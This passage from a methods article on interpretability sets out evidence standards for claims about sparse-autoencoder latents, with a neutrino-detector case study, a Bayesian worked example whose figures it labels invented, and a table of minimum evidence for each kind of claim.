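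Hoang and colleagues measured how consistent each latent's effect is by removing the latent in many contexts and comparing the changes in the model's predictions. Of 239 latents selected for tasks such as copying and translation, only three changed the predictions in one consistent direction. Among latents selected for facts about cities and countries that had enough data, 5 of 7,715 did so in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. An inconsistent effect need not count against a latent, since one that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. But a researcher cannot assume that a meaningful latent will also work for steering the model.

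Poor steering results may come from choosing the wrong latents. In 2025, AxBench, a benchmark for steering, suggested that simple methods outperform SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and named latents by matching their activity to human-labelled data. Steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but still did worse than simply prompting the model. A failure to steer is therefore weaker evidence against a latent, but it is still unclear whether the model uses the successful latents at ordinary strength.

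### Repeating the tests at every checkpoint

To claim that a model learned a concept between two checkpoints, a researcher has to show that the model fails the tests at the first and passes them at the second. The text, pass marks and search procedure should stay the same, but each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe. The untrained model at step 0 provides the baseline. If a crosscoder latent seems specific to one checkpoint, the researcher can use Latent Scaling to check whether its direction was also active at the other.

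The result is an interval, from the last checkpoint that fails to the first that passes. If a model fails at step 3,000 and passes at step 4,000, the evidence supports saying that the change happened between those steps, but not that it happened at step 4,000.

### A worked case from neutrino physics

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) applies much of this procedure to PolarBERT. The model takes in pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and estimates the direction each neutrino came from. The data were simulated, so the researchers knew the true directions and could calculate properties such as brightness exactly.

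They divided a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to test them and 2% for interventions. They chose the 1,024-latent dictionary without using any concept labels, and set the passing criteria before each test. A main candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to hold up when they compared events with similar brightness, pulse counts and directions.

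One concept was a "clean" event, with few of the pulses that are more likely to be noise. These are three of the candidates on the discovery set:

| Latent | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Clean events in the top 1%, relative to all events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 15.4 times as common | Main candidate |
| 946 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 15.2 times as common | Rejected |
| 751 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 6.1 times as common | Rejected |

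Latents 640 and 946 look equally good on their strongest examples, but only 640 passed the matching test. Latent 946 fires on 1.4% of events and misses most clean ones, which limits its AUROC even if it precisely detects a small group of clean events. This result is therefore evidence against the label "clean events" but not against every narrower label.

Latent 640 scored 0.91 again on the test set and 0.79 after matching. It also separated bright clean events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.82, so the team changed its label to "bright-clean". Similar latents appeared in all four dictionaries trained from different seeds and passed every control in three of them. A latent for noisy events passed all the applicable controls in the first dictionary but not in any of the others. If the team had trained only the first dictionary, they would have reported both latents with similar confidence.

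Removing latent 640 had little effect on one task but a large effect on another. It increased the error in the estimated direction by an average of 0.034 degrees. Removing matched latents increased it by 0.024 degrees, and the pass mark was 0.05. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the estimate by about 56 degrees. The team then trained a second output component to predict the size of the direction error, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Removing latent 640 increased this component's prediction by about 36%, far more than matched removals did, and the result held in all four dictionaries. Researchers who claim that a model uses a concept should therefore state what the model uses it for.

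Here too, failing to find a latent for a concept was weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. No latent in the final layer detected an event's depth in the ice (the best AUROC was 0.60), but one in the second layer reached 0.99. A probe also predicted which events had large direction errors with an AUROC of 0.93, although no single latent passed the tests for this.

The protocol does not include a network with random weights, which might also preserve simple properties such as brightness and noise. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on directions is more informative about what it learned during fine-tuning. A probe for total brightness explained 99.7% of the variance before fine-tuning and 96.0% afterwards, so the model did not learn about brightness from fine-tuning.

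### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher thinks a language model learned to represent false statements between checkpoints A and B. The numbers in this example are invented.

She first limits the claim to short factual statements in English and takes "represents" to mean "decodable". At B, she searches with statements about geography and finds a latent with an AUROC of 0.93, which falls to 0.86 on statements about chemistry and sport. The latent fires on "Paris is not the capital of France" but not on "Rome is not the capital of France", so it isn't just detecting "not". Similar latents appear in 8 of 10 dictionaries that vary in seed, width and L0. The best latent in a random network scores 0.58.

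To estimate how strong this evidence is, she needs a false positive rate. She creates 100 decoys, which are sets of statements about invented people and places. She labels them true or false arbitrarily, but with the same differences in wording as in her real data. The model can't know the answers, so any latent that passes is a false positive. She also runs the tests on 100 concepts that the model is known to represent:

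| Test at B | Known concepts that pass | Decoys that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Counterexamples | 80% | 12% | 6.7 |
| Both | 75% | 10% | 7.5 |

Together, the first two tests have a ratio of 7.5, which raises a 50% prior to 88%. Multiplying their separate ratios would give 20 and raise the prior to 95%, but this is valid only if passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely, both among concepts the model represents and among those it doesn't. Here, most decoys that pass the counterexamples also pass on new topics, because the same cue in the wording lets them pass both.

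She then repeats the search at A and finds no latent that passes. However, a new probe scores 0.90 at A and 0.94 at B, well above its score on the control task and the 0.60 it reaches on a random network. The lack of a passing latent at A therefore doesn't establish that the model learned the concept between A and B.

She now compares three hypotheses: the model responds only to wording, it already represented falsity at checkpoint A, or it learned to do so between A and B. She gives the first a prior of 50% and the others 25% each. By the pass rates above, a search at A fails 25% of the time if the model represents falsity there and 90% of the time if it doesn't. She estimates from similar trials that a probe passes at both checkpoints for 90% of concepts present at both, 5% of those learned in between and 4% of those never learned.

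| Evidence so far | Only wording | Already represented at A | Learned between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A latent passes both tests at B | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| No latent passes at A | 17% | 18% | 65% |
| The probe passes at A and B | 3% | 80% | 16% |

The missing latent at A was 3.6 times as likely under recent learning as under earlier learning, but the probe result was 18 times as likely under earlier learning. The final percentages depend on the assumption that the three pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, which is doubtful because the latents and the probe share test statements. She should therefore run the whole sequence on her decoys before trusting the percentages.

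Finally, she tests whether the model uses the information. When asked whether statements are true, the model is right 50% of the time at A, which is chance, and 84% of the time at B. Removing the latent at B reduces this to 66%, while each of 20 matched removals leaves it between 78% and 84%. She can claim that the model began to use information about falsity *for this task* between A and B. The model probably represented that information earlier, in the sense that it was decodable, and may already have used it for other predictions.

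### Minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A latent or probe passes on new data and counterexamples; a probe also beats a suitable control task |
| Training made the concept decodable | The same evidence, and clearly worse results from the same search or probe on a network with random weights |
| The model encodes the concept as its own unit | Matching latents across seeds, widths and L0, and interventions that distinguish the concept from its parts and from related concepts |
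| The model uses the concept for a task | Removal or transfer at ordinary strength changes the task's output as predicted, and by more than matched controls do |
| The model learned the concept between A and B | The evidence for the chosen sense at B, and failure of the same tests at A, including a new probe |
| The model lacks the concept | Sensitive probes fail at several layers, as well as searches for latents |
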